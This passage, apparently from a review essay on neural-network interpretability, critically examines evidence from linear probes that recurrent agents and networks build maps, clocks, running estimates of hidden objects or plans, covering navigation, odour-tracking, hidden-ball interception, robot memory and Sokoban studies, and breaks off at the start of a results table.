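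The transplant test was uninformative for sighted agents because they already take nearly the shortest route, which leaves a second agent little to improve on. Wijmans and colleagues also point out that a sighted agent might store something sparser than a floor plan, such as a network of connected places, and fill in the details from what it sees.

They conjecture that strategies like map-building emerge only when the learning problem has no "trivial" solution. A sighted agent can head for the goal and steer around obstacles as they come into view, so remembering walls it has passed would add little to its reward. The experiment can't confirm this because the sighted agent differed from the blind one in other ways too. It had a large image-processing network and had trained on only one of the two collections of buildings.

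A direct test would train agents that differ only in how often their depth camera goes blank, as the screen does in Flickering Pong. Truncating each agent's history would show how much of it the agent needs, and a decoder would predict only the parts of the floor plan that are out of view. If the conjecture is right, agents that see less often should need longer histories and have more accurate maps. It would count against the conjecture if agents that needed hundreds of remembered steps still had no decodable map.

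Later work on a real robot provides some indirect evidence. Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, studied a recurrent policy with a colour camera and range sensors. They erased its memory at regular intervals, in at most 20 runs per setting. Success fell from 100% to 85% with erasure every 30 seconds, and to 75% with erasure every 3 seconds. A blind agent almost always fails without memory, so sight does seem to make a long memory much less important. (All these runs also erased the memory within 2 m of the goal, which helped. Without that, success was only 40%.)

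Janny and colleagues also decoded a floor plan of the 3 × 3 m area around the robot from its memory, and the plan matched the real building well. Wijmans and colleagues could not get a similar result, but this robot's range sensors show much of that area at every step. The errors were largest in the sensors' blind spot, where a map built up over time should have helped most. The main text reports no observation baseline or untrained-network control, so the decoded plan may mostly reflect what the robot was sensing at that moment.

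### A foraging agent trained to track its position

Wijmans and colleagues gave their agents position as an input and trained them only on reward. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) withheld position and trained their agent to estimate it as well as to earn reward. The agent forages for food and water while avoiding predators. It starts in the centre of a new arena of 96 × 96 squares and sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it. It has to work out its position from its movements or from landmarks. Its memory is a GRU with 512 units. The network outputs its position relative to the start, and training penalises the squared error.

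The researchers then used linear probes to predict the agent's position 50 or 100 steps in the past or future, relative to its current position and measured along the arena's two axes. The probes did better than chance for both past and future positions, but failed when the target was measured relative to the direction the agent was facing. When the researchers removed the position objective from training, all the predictions fell to chance. The decodable position therefore came from explicit training, so this result can't support the claim that reward alone produces a map.

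In a later article of the same title for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call the ability to predict future positions "a strong indicator of planning", which they find striking because the agent had no training objective for planning. But knowing the current position may be enough to make such predictions. An agent near the eastern edge of the arena was probably further west 100 steps ago and probably will be again 100 steps from now, because it started in the centre, often returns there and can't leave the arena. A probe that reads only the current position could therefore beat the study's baseline, the average displacement. This would also explain why removing the position objective made past and future positions undecodable together. Fitting the same probes to the agent's true position would settle the question, because evidence of planning would have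 to be accuracy beyond what those probes achieve.

Wijmans and colleagues could predict the blind agents' future positions better than chance 10 steps ahead, but not over much longer periods. They attribute the limit to backtracking, since an agent that knew its route led to a dead end would not have taken it.

Removing the position objective also made the foraging agents perform worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. Tracking position would therefore have helped in the large arenas, but reward alone did not produce a position code that a linear probe could read. The agents' movement patterns hardly changed, which suggests that they could find their way by other means. They may have relied on visible landmarks, an easier solution of the kind Wijmans and colleagues have in mind. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could not study this in detail because they could not record the exact locations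 of all the trees, rocks and lakes.

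## Odour-tracking agents and the time since the last scent

The time since an event is a much simpler quantity than a floor plan, but it also depends on history. When an insect follows a smell to its source, wind breaks the odour into separate puffs, so the insect often smells nothing. It can't tell from what it smells at that moment whether the last puff passed a fifth of a second ago or two seconds ago. Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, trained recurrent policies on a simulation of this task and looked in their hidden states for quantities that depend on history.

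### Finding the source of a broken plume

The source releases puffs at random times in a two-dimensional 12 × 10 m arena. A wind of 0.5 m/s carries them away while they drift sideways, spread out and grow fainter. The agent starts in or near the plume, facing a random direction. It has 300 steps, or 12 seconds, to get within 0.2 m of the source, and the episode ends early if it strays more than 2 m from the plume.

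At each step the agent receives three numbers: the odour concentration where it is, and the two components of the wind relative to its own body. It has no camera, compass or position reading. It chooses how far to turn and how fast to fly forward. Its memory is a plain recurrent network with 64 units and none of the gates of an LSTM:

$$h_t = \tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b).$$

Here $x_t$ is the current observation, and training sets the weights $W_h$, $W_x$ and $b$. *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (Singh, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021), a preprint of the study, gives the full reward. The agent earns 100 points for reaching the source and a little for every step that brings it closer. It loses 10 points for straying and a small amount for each step it takes. Without the rewards for getting closer, training was too slow to be practical.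 The agents trained for 1 million steps in steady wind, then for 4 million in wind that changed direction about every 3 seconds. The researchers trained 14 networks and analysed the five that found the source most often.

The agents' behaviour depended on how long ago they had last smelled the odour. While puffs came less than half a second apart, they flew towards the source, often weaving in and out of the plume's edge. After about half a second without scent, they made large movements, usually across the wind. After 1.0 to 1.5 seconds, depending on the agent, they began to spiral or swing from side to side. Singh and colleagues call these behaviours "tracking", "recovering" and "lost". Flying insects also surge upwind in an odour and cast across the wind when they lose it, though their casts gradually widen, unlike the agents' spirals. The researchers chose the time thresholds by looking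 at the trajectories, so the boundaries between behaviours are sharp partly because of how the behaviours were defined.

### What they decoded

The evidence for head direction and the time since the last scent is visual. Singh and colleagues reduced the hidden states to a few dimensions, plotted them and coloured each point by the quantity's true value. Both quantities varied visibly across the plots, but they report no decoding score for either.

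Head direction is also a weak test of memory in steady wind. The wind's direction over the ground is then constant, so the wind direction relative to the body nearly determines which way the agent is facing. The time since the last scent is a better target, but the current observation can partly reveal it too, because lost agents change their flying speed and the wind reading appears to include the airflow from the agent's own movement. A probe for elapsed time therefore needs a baseline that uses only the current observation. The comparison should use only steps without scent, because on steps with scent the elapsed time is zero and the current observation reveals it.

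The researchers give scores for two running averages, one of odour concentration and one of "encounters", a signal that equals 1 when the agent enters a patch of odour and 0 otherwise. Both averages give recent steps more weight. For each agent, the researchers fitted linear models to the hidden state for many window lengths and kept the length with the best fit, which was 6–12 steps for concentration and 40–62 for encounters.

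They also tested whether history helps predict the agent's actions. They sorted the actions into six classes, such as a fast left turn, and trained a random forest, a standard classifier built from many decision trees, to predict the class. One version received only the current observation, while the other also received head direction, elapsed time and the two averages.

| Agent | $R^2$, average concentration | $R^2$, average encounters | Action accuracy, current observation | Action accuracy, history added |
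|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The lower $R^2$ values are probably better evidence of memory than the higher ones. By the usual convention, an 8-step average keeps 7/9 of its old value at each step and adds 2/9 of the new reading. If successive readings were independent, the latest one would explain $1 - (7/9)^2$, or about 40%, of the average's variance. Successive odour readings are correlated, so the true share is probably higher. For a 46-step average of independent values, the same calculation gives 8%. A score near 0.6 for encounters is therefore hard to reach from the current observation alone.

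Tracking these averages might not be hard for an untrained network. With the study's initial weights, some patterns of activity faded so slowly that they would have outlasted a whole episode. The study reports no decoding scores for untrained networks, so the effect of training on how well these averages can be decoded is unknown.

Elapsed time was always one of the classifier's two most useful inputs, similar in usefulness to the wind component along the agent's body. This supports the idea that history affects the agents' actions. But the classifier received the true elapsed time from the simulator, not a value decoded from the hidden state, and other features of the agent's recent flight also change as time without scent increases. To test whether the agent uses the time encoded in its hidden state, an experimenter would have to change that encoded time and see whether the agent starts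 to spiral sooner or later.

### A fading trace as a clock

Even a perfect score for elapsed time would not show that the agent has a model of the plume. Suppose one unit jumps to 1 whenever the agent smells the odour and otherwise keeps 90% of its value at each step. After $n$ steps without scent, its activity is

$$h = 0.9^n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\log h}{\log 0.9}.$$

| Steps since the last scent | Activity |
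|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 0.04 |

At an activity of 0.35, for example, the formula gives 10 steps. The unit's activity determines the elapsed time exactly, even though it contains no information about wind, puffs or the source. A linear probe can't take the logarithm, but it can still estimate the elapsed time well. If $n$ is uniformly distributed from 1 to 30, the best linear fit to this one unit has an $R^2$ of 0.87, which rises to 0.99 for a unit that keeps 97% of its activity per step. A policy could also use the activity directly, for instance by starting to spiral once it falls below 0.04.

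The trained networks probably contain something like this trace. The average concentration, which linear models recovered well, is itself a trace that shrinks by a constant factor at every step without scent. Singh and colleagues also estimated how quickly small disturbances to the hidden state fade. A disturbance that keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of its size per step has a timescale of $\tau = 1/|\ln\lambda|$ steps, which is 9.5 steps for $\lambda = 0.9$. Most timescales were below about 12 steps, and the longest in each agent was between 57 and 117.

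In the example, the unit always jumps to 1. If it jumped to the concentration of the puff instead, a puff one third as strong would leave a trace that looked about ten steps older. An experimenter could test for this by varying the strength of the last puff while keeping the elapsed time fixed. If the decoded time shifted by the predicted amount, the probe would be reading a trace of concentration. If it stayed the same, the network would have done a real computation to separate time from strength. Even that computation could be simple, because the ratio of two traces that fade at different rates depends only on time.

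A clock of this kind can also be enough to search well. *Smart strategies to navigate turbulent odor plumes reorienting to local wind* (2026) describes an agent whose only internal variable is the time since the last detection. It chooses its movements relative to a running average of the local wind direction. In a mild steady wind, its learned policy beat "cast-and-surge", a standard strategy modelled on insects, regardless of the period over which the wind was averaged. An agent can therefore track well and have a decodable clock without an internal map of the plume.

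To find evidence of a plume model, a probe should target something that elapsed time alone can't determine, such as the direction to the nearest part of the plume. The experimenter could compare scentless periods of equal length in which the wind turned at different moments, so that the plume would be in different places even if the elapsed time and current wind were the same. The probe would have to predict the plume's position better than a strong predictor that receives only the elapsed time, the current wind and the last odour reading.

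### Steady wind and changing wind

Singh and colleagues also varied how much memory the agents had and how much the task seemed to require. They trained feedforward networks, which carry no hidden state between time steps, with input histories of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 time steps. They then tested the best five networks of each kind from the same 240 starting conditions in each wind pattern.

In steady wind, a longer history had no statistically significant effect on how often the networks found the source. When the wind changed direction, networks with longer histories succeeded significantly more often. The recurrent agents generally did better than all of these networks, by the widest margin in changing wind. The researchers conclude that reflexes and a memory of less than half a second may be enough for steady plumes, while changing plumes require a longer memory.

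This comparison is stronger evidence than a single probe score because it tests a prediction about when memory should matter. A high probe score could come from a leak in the observation, from traces of past inputs that even a random network retains, or from computation by the probe itself. None of these would make extra history more useful to the policy when the wind changes. The comparison also measures success at the task, so it bears on whether the networks use information from the past as well as whether they store it. But it doesn't identify what they remember. Extra history might help them estimate elapsed time, detect a change in the wind or smooth out a patchy signal.

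It is also weaker evidence for long memories than it first appears. Twelve steps last 0.48 seconds, while the wind changed about every 3 seconds, or 75 steps, so most of the time even the longest history did not reach back to the last change. The case for memories longer than half a second therefore depends on the recurrent agents' advantage, but those agents also trained differently. They trained for 5 million steps and began in steady wind, while the feedforward networks trained for 2 million, all in changing wind. The preprint reports that both kinds of network had converged and that starting in steady wind did not help the feedforward ones. This makes training a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. Feedforward networks with histories of 25, 75 and 150 steps would have tested the claim directly, though such large inputs might be harder to learn from.

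Varying the gaps between puffs would also change the demand for memory. *Emergence of a Flow-Assisted Casting Strategy for Olfactory Navigation* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best memory length matched the typical time without a detection. An experimenter could train one group of agents on plumes with short gaps and another on plumes with long gaps, then feed both groups the same recorded histories. If training with long gaps leads a network to track elapsed time, a probe should recover long elapsed times better from the second group. All of the agents in the 2023 study finished their training in changing wind, so the study can't show whether changing wind produced the memory.

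One behaviour in changing wind suggests that the agents tracked more than the time since the last scent. After the wind turned by 45°, they flew on average along the centreline of the existing plume, at about 45° to the new wind. No single observation shows where the centreline runs, so the agents might have inferred its direction from past encounters. They might also have followed it without representing its direction, by turning back whenever they crossed the plume's edge. The researchers did not try to decode the centreline's direction, which would have helped to decide between these explanations.

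### Loops in the hidden state

Five to eight dimensions accounted for 90% of the variance in the 64 hidden units. During tracking, the hidden activity traced a funnel-like shape. In four of the five agents, it followed a loop while the agent was lost, with periods of 17, 18, 19 and 28 steps. In four of the five, the hidden state also took longer to approach its typical "lost" pattern after the agent left the plume than to approach its "tracking" pattern after the agent re-entered. Flies show a similar asymmetry, taking about twice as long to start casting after losing an odour as to surge after meeting one.

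Singh and colleagues compare the loops to limit cycles, which are closed paths that a system returns to after a small push. Such a cycle is a poor record of long elapsed times. If the hidden state repeats exactly every 17 steps, it is the same after 40 steps without scent as after 57, and no probe can tell the two apart. The observed loops were only approximately periodic, so a slow drift could still carry some information about elapsed time. Plotting a probe's error against elapsed time would show whether the hidden state stops encoding it once the agent is lost.

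The evidence for true limit cycles is stronger in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, where Li and colleagues pushed the hidden state off its path and watched it return. Their agents solved the same maze or game level repeatedly, restarting each time but keeping their memory. Once an agent had settled on a route, its hidden state returned to almost exactly the same point in every round. Small disturbances shrank in the trained networks but grew in random ones. Recovery took much longer in two games with many moving opponents or prey.

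In the explanation Li and colleagues propose, a repeated route gives the network the same sequence of observations in every round. If each update also multiplies the distance between any two nearby hidden states by at most $\lambda < 1$, a round of $T$ steps multiplies it by at most $\lambda^T$. Different starting states in the same region therefore converge on a single repeating path, and the hidden state loses information about where it started and how many rounds the network has completed.

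The hidden state still contained information that the policy used. In one experiment, Li and colleagues copied a hidden state from a settled cycle into agents at the start of an episode. They kept only the dimensions most closely correlated with the shape of the route and randomised the rest. The agents typically settled on the route after about 50 steps instead of 250. Randomising only the route-related dimensions removed this advantage. This is direct evidence that the policy uses the information in those dimensions, although that information could be a memory of the route instead of a map of the maze.

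It is unclear whether the same explanation applies to the lost odour-tracking agents, which loop within a single episode. An agent flying in circles feels the wind from each side in turn, so its turning supplies a repeating input. If that input produces the loop in a network that shrinks differences, the hidden state should settle at a fixed point when the wind reading is held constant. But Singh and colleagues found no fixed points in their networks, and training had given the recurrent weights some directions in which small disturbances can grow. The agents' loops might therefore continue without a changing input.

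## A ball that passes behind a screen: running estimate or stored answer

When an odour-tracking agent loses the scent, its hidden state keeps changing, but the state could change without containing an updated estimate of anything. A ball that has rolled behind a screen is a better test because its position keeps changing in a known way.

Suppose a network has to place a paddle where the ball will come out. It could move an estimate of the ball's position forward at every step, which is what the claim about internal simulation requires. It could also compute the landing point once, as the ball disappears, and store the answer until the ball arrives. Either method puts the paddle in the right place, so success at the task doesn't show which one the network uses. Decoding can show it or fail to, depending on how the experimenter fits the probe.

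### One probe for all the hidden steps

A ball goes behind a screen at position 10, its launch position, moving 3 units per step. After $m$ hidden steps it is at $10 + 3m$. Suppose the network stores the numbers 10 and 3 at that moment and nothing in its memory changes afterwards. An experimenter records many such trials with different launch positions $x_0$ and speeds $v$, and fits a separate linear probe for each value of $m$. The probe for step $m$ can compute

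$$\hat x_m = x_0 + m v,$$

which is a weighted sum of the two stored numbers, with weights 1 and $m$. It is exactly right for every ball. The decoded position seems to move behind the screen, but all of the movement comes from switching probes.

A single linear probe shared across all steps has only one weight for $v$, so its output for a given ball never changes. With five hidden steps, the best weight is the average value of $m$, which is 3, and the probe outputs 10 + 3 × 3 = 19 at every step. A network with a running estimate adds $v$ to its stored position at each step, so the shared probe can read that position directly.

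| Hidden steps | True position | Frozen code, separate probes | Frozen code, shared probe | Running estimate, shared probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 19 | 13 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 19 | 16 |
| 3 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| 4 | 22 | 22 | 19 | 22 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 19 | 25 |

The shared probe can still get a high overall score on the frozen code. If launch positions have a standard deviation of 20, and balls move left or right at 3 units per step with equal chance, the probe's $R^2$ over the five steps is 0.96, because most of the variation in position comes from where the balls started. The experimenter should therefore check that the decoded position moves correctly within each trial, or compare the score with that of the same kind of probe given only the launch position and speed.

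A network can also pass the test by storing a clock. Suppose its memory contains $x_0$, $v$ and the number of hidden steps $m$, perhaps as a fading trace like the one described for the odour-tracking agents. If every ball moves at speed 3, a shared linear probe can compute the exact position as $x_0 + 3m$, although the network has never updated a position. If speeds are 2, 3 or 4 with equal chance, the clock still removes 93% of the shared probe's squared error. It removes none if equally many balls move in each direction at the same speeds, because the probe would have to add the clock for some balls and subtract it for others. A nonlinear probe can succeed even then by multiplying $m$ by $v$. The test therefore works best with a linear probe and balls that move both ways.

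Failing the test is not conclusive either, since a network could update its estimate correctly while encoding it in different activations from step to step.

### Networks trained to intercept a hidden ball

Rajalingham, Piccato and Jazayeri (2022), in *Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables*, gave this kind of problem to people, monkeys and neural networks. In their game, M-Pong, a ball crosses a frame from left to right toward a paddle at the right edge and may bounce once off the top or bottom wall. A large rectangle hides the ball for about 0.9 seconds on average along the way. Twelve people and two monkeys played 200 combinations of starting position and velocity. The monkeys had practised with a visible ball and did well in their first session with the rectangle.

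The researchers also trained several hundred LSTMs and GRUs, mostly with 10 or 20 units. Each network received compressed video frames and produced a paddle position. All the networks were trained to have the paddle in the right place when the ball arrived, and three of the four groups were also trained to track the ball. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* (Rajalingham, Sohn and Jazayeri, 2025), a later study of monkeys, reports each group's average distance between paddle and ball.

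| Player | Tracking objective | Average error (degrees of visual angle) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | None | 1.72 |
| Networks | Ball's position while visible | 1.88 |
| Networks | Position throughout, one readout | 2.25 |
| Networks | Position throughout, separate readouts for visible and hidden periods | 2.02 |
| Monkey M | – | 1.02 |
| Monkey P | – | 0.84 |

The networks without a tracking objective could also solve the task, and their average error was the smallest of the four groups. This is possible because the ball's starting position and velocity determine where it lands, so a sufficiently nonlinear function can produce the answer without following the ball. (The paddle reached 1.25 degrees to either side of its centre, so the average network was not very good at the game, but some networks performed about as well as the people and monkeys.)

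These networks learned by supervision, not from reward. Training adjusted the weights to bring each network's output closer to the correct paddle position. Unlike the recurrent policies in earlier sections, these networks also produced outputs that did not affect their later inputs. The results therefore show what recurrent networks can learn when training supplies the answers, not whether a policy trained on reward alone would learn to track the ball.

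The researchers measured tracking in every network by fitting the shared probe from the example, a single linear readout of the ball's position, to all time steps, visible and hidden. They then averaged its error over the steps when the ball was hidden. The group trained to track the ball with a single readout was almost certain to do well on this measure, because its training objective was nearly the same as the test. The measure also includes horizontal position, which can be partly predicted from elapsed time because the ball always moves right. Vertical position is a better test, since the ball can move up or down.

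The study mainly aimed to find out which networks make the same mistakes as people. For each of the 200 conditions, the researchers calculated how far above or below the ball the paddle ended up on average, then removed the part predicted by a straight-line fit to the true landing point. They correlated each network's pattern of errors with the human pattern, adjusting for noise. The correlation was 0.89 for the monkeys and 0.95 for a comparison between people.

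A network's performance at the game explained almost none of the variation in how closely its errors resembled those of people ($R^2$ = 0.01) or monkeys ($R^2$ = 0.00002). The error of the shared readout explained far more ($R^2$ = 0.36 for people and 0.39 for monkeys). Networks made more human-like errors when the hidden ball's position was easier to decode from their activity. Slow, smooth activity might have explained this, since a ball's position changes smoothly. To test this, Rajalingham and colleagues trained more networks to have smooth activity but not to track the ball. These networks made more human-like errors than networks trained only to intercept the ball, but less human-like errors than networks trained to track it with separate readouts.

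This is evidence that people and monkeys track the hidden ball, but their errors could also come from calculating its landing point once. Both species made larger errors when the ball moved further up or down behind the rectangle, as if they expected it to stay near the height at which it disappeared. The researchers note that a noisy step-by-step simulation would produce this pattern if it underestimated vertical speed. A single calculation using the same underestimated speed would also fall short by more on longer vertical movements.

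The networks' hidden states also contained the ball's velocity while the ball was out of sight. A linear readout recovered velocity better from networks trained to track, even though velocity was not a training target. A running estimate needs velocity to work out the next position, so this result fits internal simulation. But the frozen code in the example also contains the speed, so the result doesn't rule out a stored answer.

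The 2025 study tested more directly for a stored answer by trying to decode the landing point throughout the trial. Decoding accuracy rose gradually in all of the networks, including those trained only to intercept. If a network had computed the landing point early and stored it in a linearly readable form, accuracy should have risen early and stayed high. The networks trained only to intercept also tended to have a less readable estimate of the hidden ball's position than networks trained to track it, so they don't fit the simplest version of either strategy. They may have transformed the information gradually in a way that neither linear readout captures.

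### Recordings from monkeys

For the 2025 study, Rajalingham and colleagues recorded from 1,889 neurons in two monkeys' dorsomedial frontal cortex, a brain area involved in timing. The monkeys played 79 of the M-Pong conditions, 26 of which included a bounce. The researchers averaged each neuron's activity over repeated trials and summarised the population's activity with 50 factors. They tested two hypotheses that correspond to the two kinds of probe. The stronger hypothesis is that a fixed linear decoder recovers the ball's position at every moment, while the weaker one is that the decoder's weights must change over time.

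The researchers fitted the fixed decoder on half of the conditions and tested it on the rest, where its output had a correlation of 0.97 with the ball's horizontal position and 0.83 with its vertical position. Accuracy was stable over time and did not differ significantly between the visible and hidden periods. The decoder also generalised between conditions with and without bounces.

The horizontal result is weaker evidence than it looks because horizontal position is closely related to elapsed time, as the researchers note. The vertical result is more informative. Activity that stayed fixed after the ball disappeared could still produce a fairly high correlation across trials, but the decoder's errors should then grow as the ball moves away from that point. The decoder's accuracy was stable, which suggests that the activity followed the ball and is good evidence of correct updating, at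 least on average across trials.

The monkeys could look anywhere, and their gaze stayed fairly close to the hidden ball. A decoder might therefore pick up eye position instead of a separate estimate of the ball's position. When the researchers controlled for eye movements, hand movements and time within the trial, the correlations with the ball's position stayed above 0.6. Models of individual neurons also attributed more variance uniquely to the ball than to the eyes or the hand.

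The same neurons contained information about the landing point from about 250 milliseconds after the ball started moving, long before it went out of sight. Errors in this early prediction correlated with the monkeys' own errors. The monkeys may therefore have used both strategies, making a quick guess at the landing point and then refining it by following the ball. But a two-stage decoder that first recovered the ball's position and velocity, then used them to predict the landing point, did almost as well. The researchers are therefore cautious about the early guess, since the decoder, rather than the neurons, may have done the extrapolation.

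The researchers also compared the neurons with their earlier networks, which they had trained before recording any neurons. For each network, they measured the distances between all pairs of hidden states while the ball was out of sight, and correlated these with the distances between the corresponding patterns of brain activity. Across networks, the accuracy of the shared readout explained 52% of the variation in similarity to the brain, while success at the task explained 24%. This strengthens the case that the monkeys' brains tracked the ball. But the researchers did not alter the neurons' activity to see whether the paddle moved differently, so they could not show that the monkeys used the estimate.

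### A robot memory that changes while its target is hidden

In October 2026, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*, reported a robot memory that keeps changing while a target is hidden. Their policies learn by imitating demonstrations, and their memory takes account of how many seconds have passed between observations. At each update, a network proposes a new value $\hat h_n$ for each memory channel and a time constant $\tau_n$. The channel then moves part of the way to the new value:

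$$h_n = k_n h_{n-1} + (1 - k_n)\,\hat h_n, \qquad k_n = e^{-\Delta_n/\tau_n},$$

where $\Delta_n$ is the time since the last observation. With a time constant of 1 second and an observation every 0.1 seconds, a channel covers about 10% of the remaining distance at each update.

In one simulated sequence, a target moved at 0.16 metres per second and disappeared after 0.35 seconds. The robot stood still, so its observation stayed the same for the rest of the 1.3-second sequence. The researchers selected two of the 128 memory channels for display, and both kept changing throughout this period.

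This shows only that activity changes. The update rule makes a channel keep changing until it reaches the proposed value, whether or not that value is related to the target. A channel that was losing information about the target would change too.

The researchers also trained linear probes to predict the target's velocity from the memory, but only at one moment, which in the main version of the task was 0.05 seconds after the target disappeared. Half of the targets moved in each direction, at 0.08, 0.12 or 0.16 metres per second.

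| Input to the probe | Average error, velocity with direction (m/s) | Average error, speed alone (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 0.120 | 0.027 |
| First visible frame | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Last visible frame | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| Memory | 0.010 | 0.009 |

A single visible frame was enough to identify the direction of motion every time, so the target's location must have revealed it. The last visible frame also contained some information about speed, presumably because faster targets had travelled further by then. The memory did better than either frame, which is reasonable evidence that it held information from more than one frame. But a velocity decoded only once, just after the target disappears, could equally well come from a stored code that doesn't change while the target is hidden.

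The policy used its memory. It had to touch the hidden target while nearly matching its velocity, and one version succeeded in 55.3% of trials. Erasing the memory once, just after the target disappeared, reduced this to 2.3%. For a version built on a larger robot model, success fell from 47.3% to 5.0%. The policy therefore needed something from before the erasure, which could have been the target's last position and velocity.

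Liang and colleagues also gave the memory false time intervals without changing the actual timing of the task. With irregular observations, halving the reported intervals cut the first version's success from 56.3% to 12.7%, and doubling them cut it to 33.0%. False intervals could disrupt both the velocity estimate while the target is visible and any updating after it disappears. Changing the intervals only while the target is hidden would separate these effects.

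The study therefore provides evidence of stored velocity and changing activity, but not of correct updating. Fitting one linear probe to the target's position at every hidden step could test for updating. The task suits this test because targets move equally often in both directions, so a signal of elapsed time would give a linear probe little help.

### Blocks that move out of view

Another October 2026 study did decode hidden positions over time, though the network was a world model trained to predict video frames, not a policy. McMillen and Yilmaz (2026), in *Grid or Nodes?*, tested FloWM, whose memory is a map of the floor around a moving agent. FloWM keeps five copies of this map, each a grid of 33 × 33 cells with 256 learned features per cell. One copy stays still, and the other four each shift one cell per step in a different direction along the floor's axes. If the network writes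 a block into the copy that matches the block's motion, the shift carries the block along while it is out of sight.

Six coloured blocks slid across a room and bounced off its walls. FloWM received 70 video frames and the agent's actions, then only the actions for another 70 steps. At each of these later steps, a probe had to identify each block's exact cell. Random guesses would be right less than 0.1% of the time. Each probe was shared across all the steps.

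McMillen and Yilmaz used two kinds of probe. The linear probe scored each cell from that cell's own features, so it could find a block only if the memory stored it in the right place. The convolutional probe was a large network that received the whole grid. For blocks outside the camera's field of view, the linear probe was right 66% of the time and the convolutional probe 89%. The convolutional probe therefore computed part of the answer, by combining information from neighbouring cells or combining features nonlinearly. It had 7.06 million parameters for each block colour, more than half as many as FloWM.

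Even the linear probe's 66% accuracy is strong evidence of correct updating, because a memory that never changed would put most blocks in the wrong cell within a step or two. The convolutional probe was still 89% to 90% accurate for blocks last seen 10 to 99 steps earlier.

Most of this updating comes from FloWM's design, since its developers built in the shifts, but the network had to learn to handle bounces. The blocks moved one cell per step between walls 16 cells apart, so a block unseen for 50 steps had bounced at least three times. To follow it, FloWM had to move the block's features at each bounce from one copy of the grid to the copy that shifts the opposite way. The network therefore seems to have learned at least part of the rule for how blocks move.

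The probes did better on blocks that would have been in the camera's view, by 8 points with the convolutional probe, although FloWM received no frames for those blocks either. McMillen and Yilmaz attribute the advantage to FloWM writing its own predicted frames back into its memory. An experimenter who cuts off the input to such a network should therefore check whether the network is replacing it with its own predictions.

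McMillen and Yilmaz found that the updating failed when blocks moved diagonally or at two cells per step, which the five copies could not represent. For comparison, they used a Kalman tracker, a hand-written program that stores each block's position and velocity as numbers. Like the belief update, it alternates between prediction and correction. The simulator gave the tracker slightly noisy block positions and the true location of the walls, so the comparison does not show that the tracker is a better system overall.

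| Memory | One cell per step along an axis | Diagonal | Two cells per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FloWM, as released | 72.7% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| FloWM, further training on the new motions | 39.1% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| FloWM, trained from scratch on the new motions | 16.8% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| Tracker, speeds of 0 and 1 allowed | 89.9% | 93.1% | 4.9% |
| Tracker, speeds of 0, 1 and 2 allowed | 91.0% | 94.1% | 93.9% |

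These figures are for blocks out of view. FloWM's learned layers could in principle have extended its five built-in motions, but neither kind of extra training made them do so. The model trained from scratch also performed poorly in general, so its low scores may partly reflect the training procedure.

The tracker failed on fast blocks for a similar reason. It estimated each block's velocity from noisy positions and then rounded it to an allowed speed. When the only allowed speeds were 0 and 1, it moved its estimates of the fast blocks at the wrong speed and found 4.9% of them. Without rounding, it found 59.5%. A memory can therefore contain a running estimate and still fail a test of decoded position if the rule that updates the estimate is wrong. Comparing the decoded path with the true one at each step would distinguish this from a frozen code, because the decoded block would move, but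 at the wrong speed.

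## A Sokoban agent and the decoding of future moves

The agents in the preceding sections had to remember things they could no longer see. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, the whole board is always visible, so decoding the position of a box would not test memory. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, instead searched a Sokoban agent's hidden state for moves the agent had not made yet.

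### The game and the agent

The board has 8 × 8 squares, with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent moves one square at a time, and moving into a box pushes it one square further, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The agent can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step.

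The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its hidden state is laid out like the board, with a cell vector of 32 activations for every square in each of its three LSTM layers. Each layer updates a square's vector from the activations of that square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. It is "model-free", meaning that it has no built-in model of the game and is never trained to predict the board. After 250 million steps of training on reward, it solved 97.3% of new levels.

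DRC agents solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps first. This would make sense if they were planning, but behaviour alone can't rule out that they are following a large collection of learned rules of thumb.

### Decoding the plan

For each square, Bush and colleagues probed for the direction in which the agent will next enter the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Either label can also be "never". Both labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after each episode had ended.

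These quantities differ in kind from a ball's velocity or a cube's size. The game is deterministic, and the trained agent always takes the action it scores highest. If its memory starts out the same in every level, as is usual, the first observation determines everything that follows. The hidden state then adds zero bits of conditional information to that observation. It can still add usable information, in the sense of Xu and colleagues, by computing the future in a form that a linear probe can read.

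The smallest probe used only the square's 32 activations, and a larger one used the 3 × 3 block around it. The baselines were the same probes applied to the observation. Because the answer for most squares is "never", Bush and colleagues scored the probes by macro F1. The F1 score for an answer combines how often the probe is right when it predicts that answer with the share of true cases it finds, and macro F1 is the average over the five answers. A probe that always predicted "never" would score just under 0.2. The averages below are calculated from the paper's scores for each answer.

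| Quantity and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Observation |
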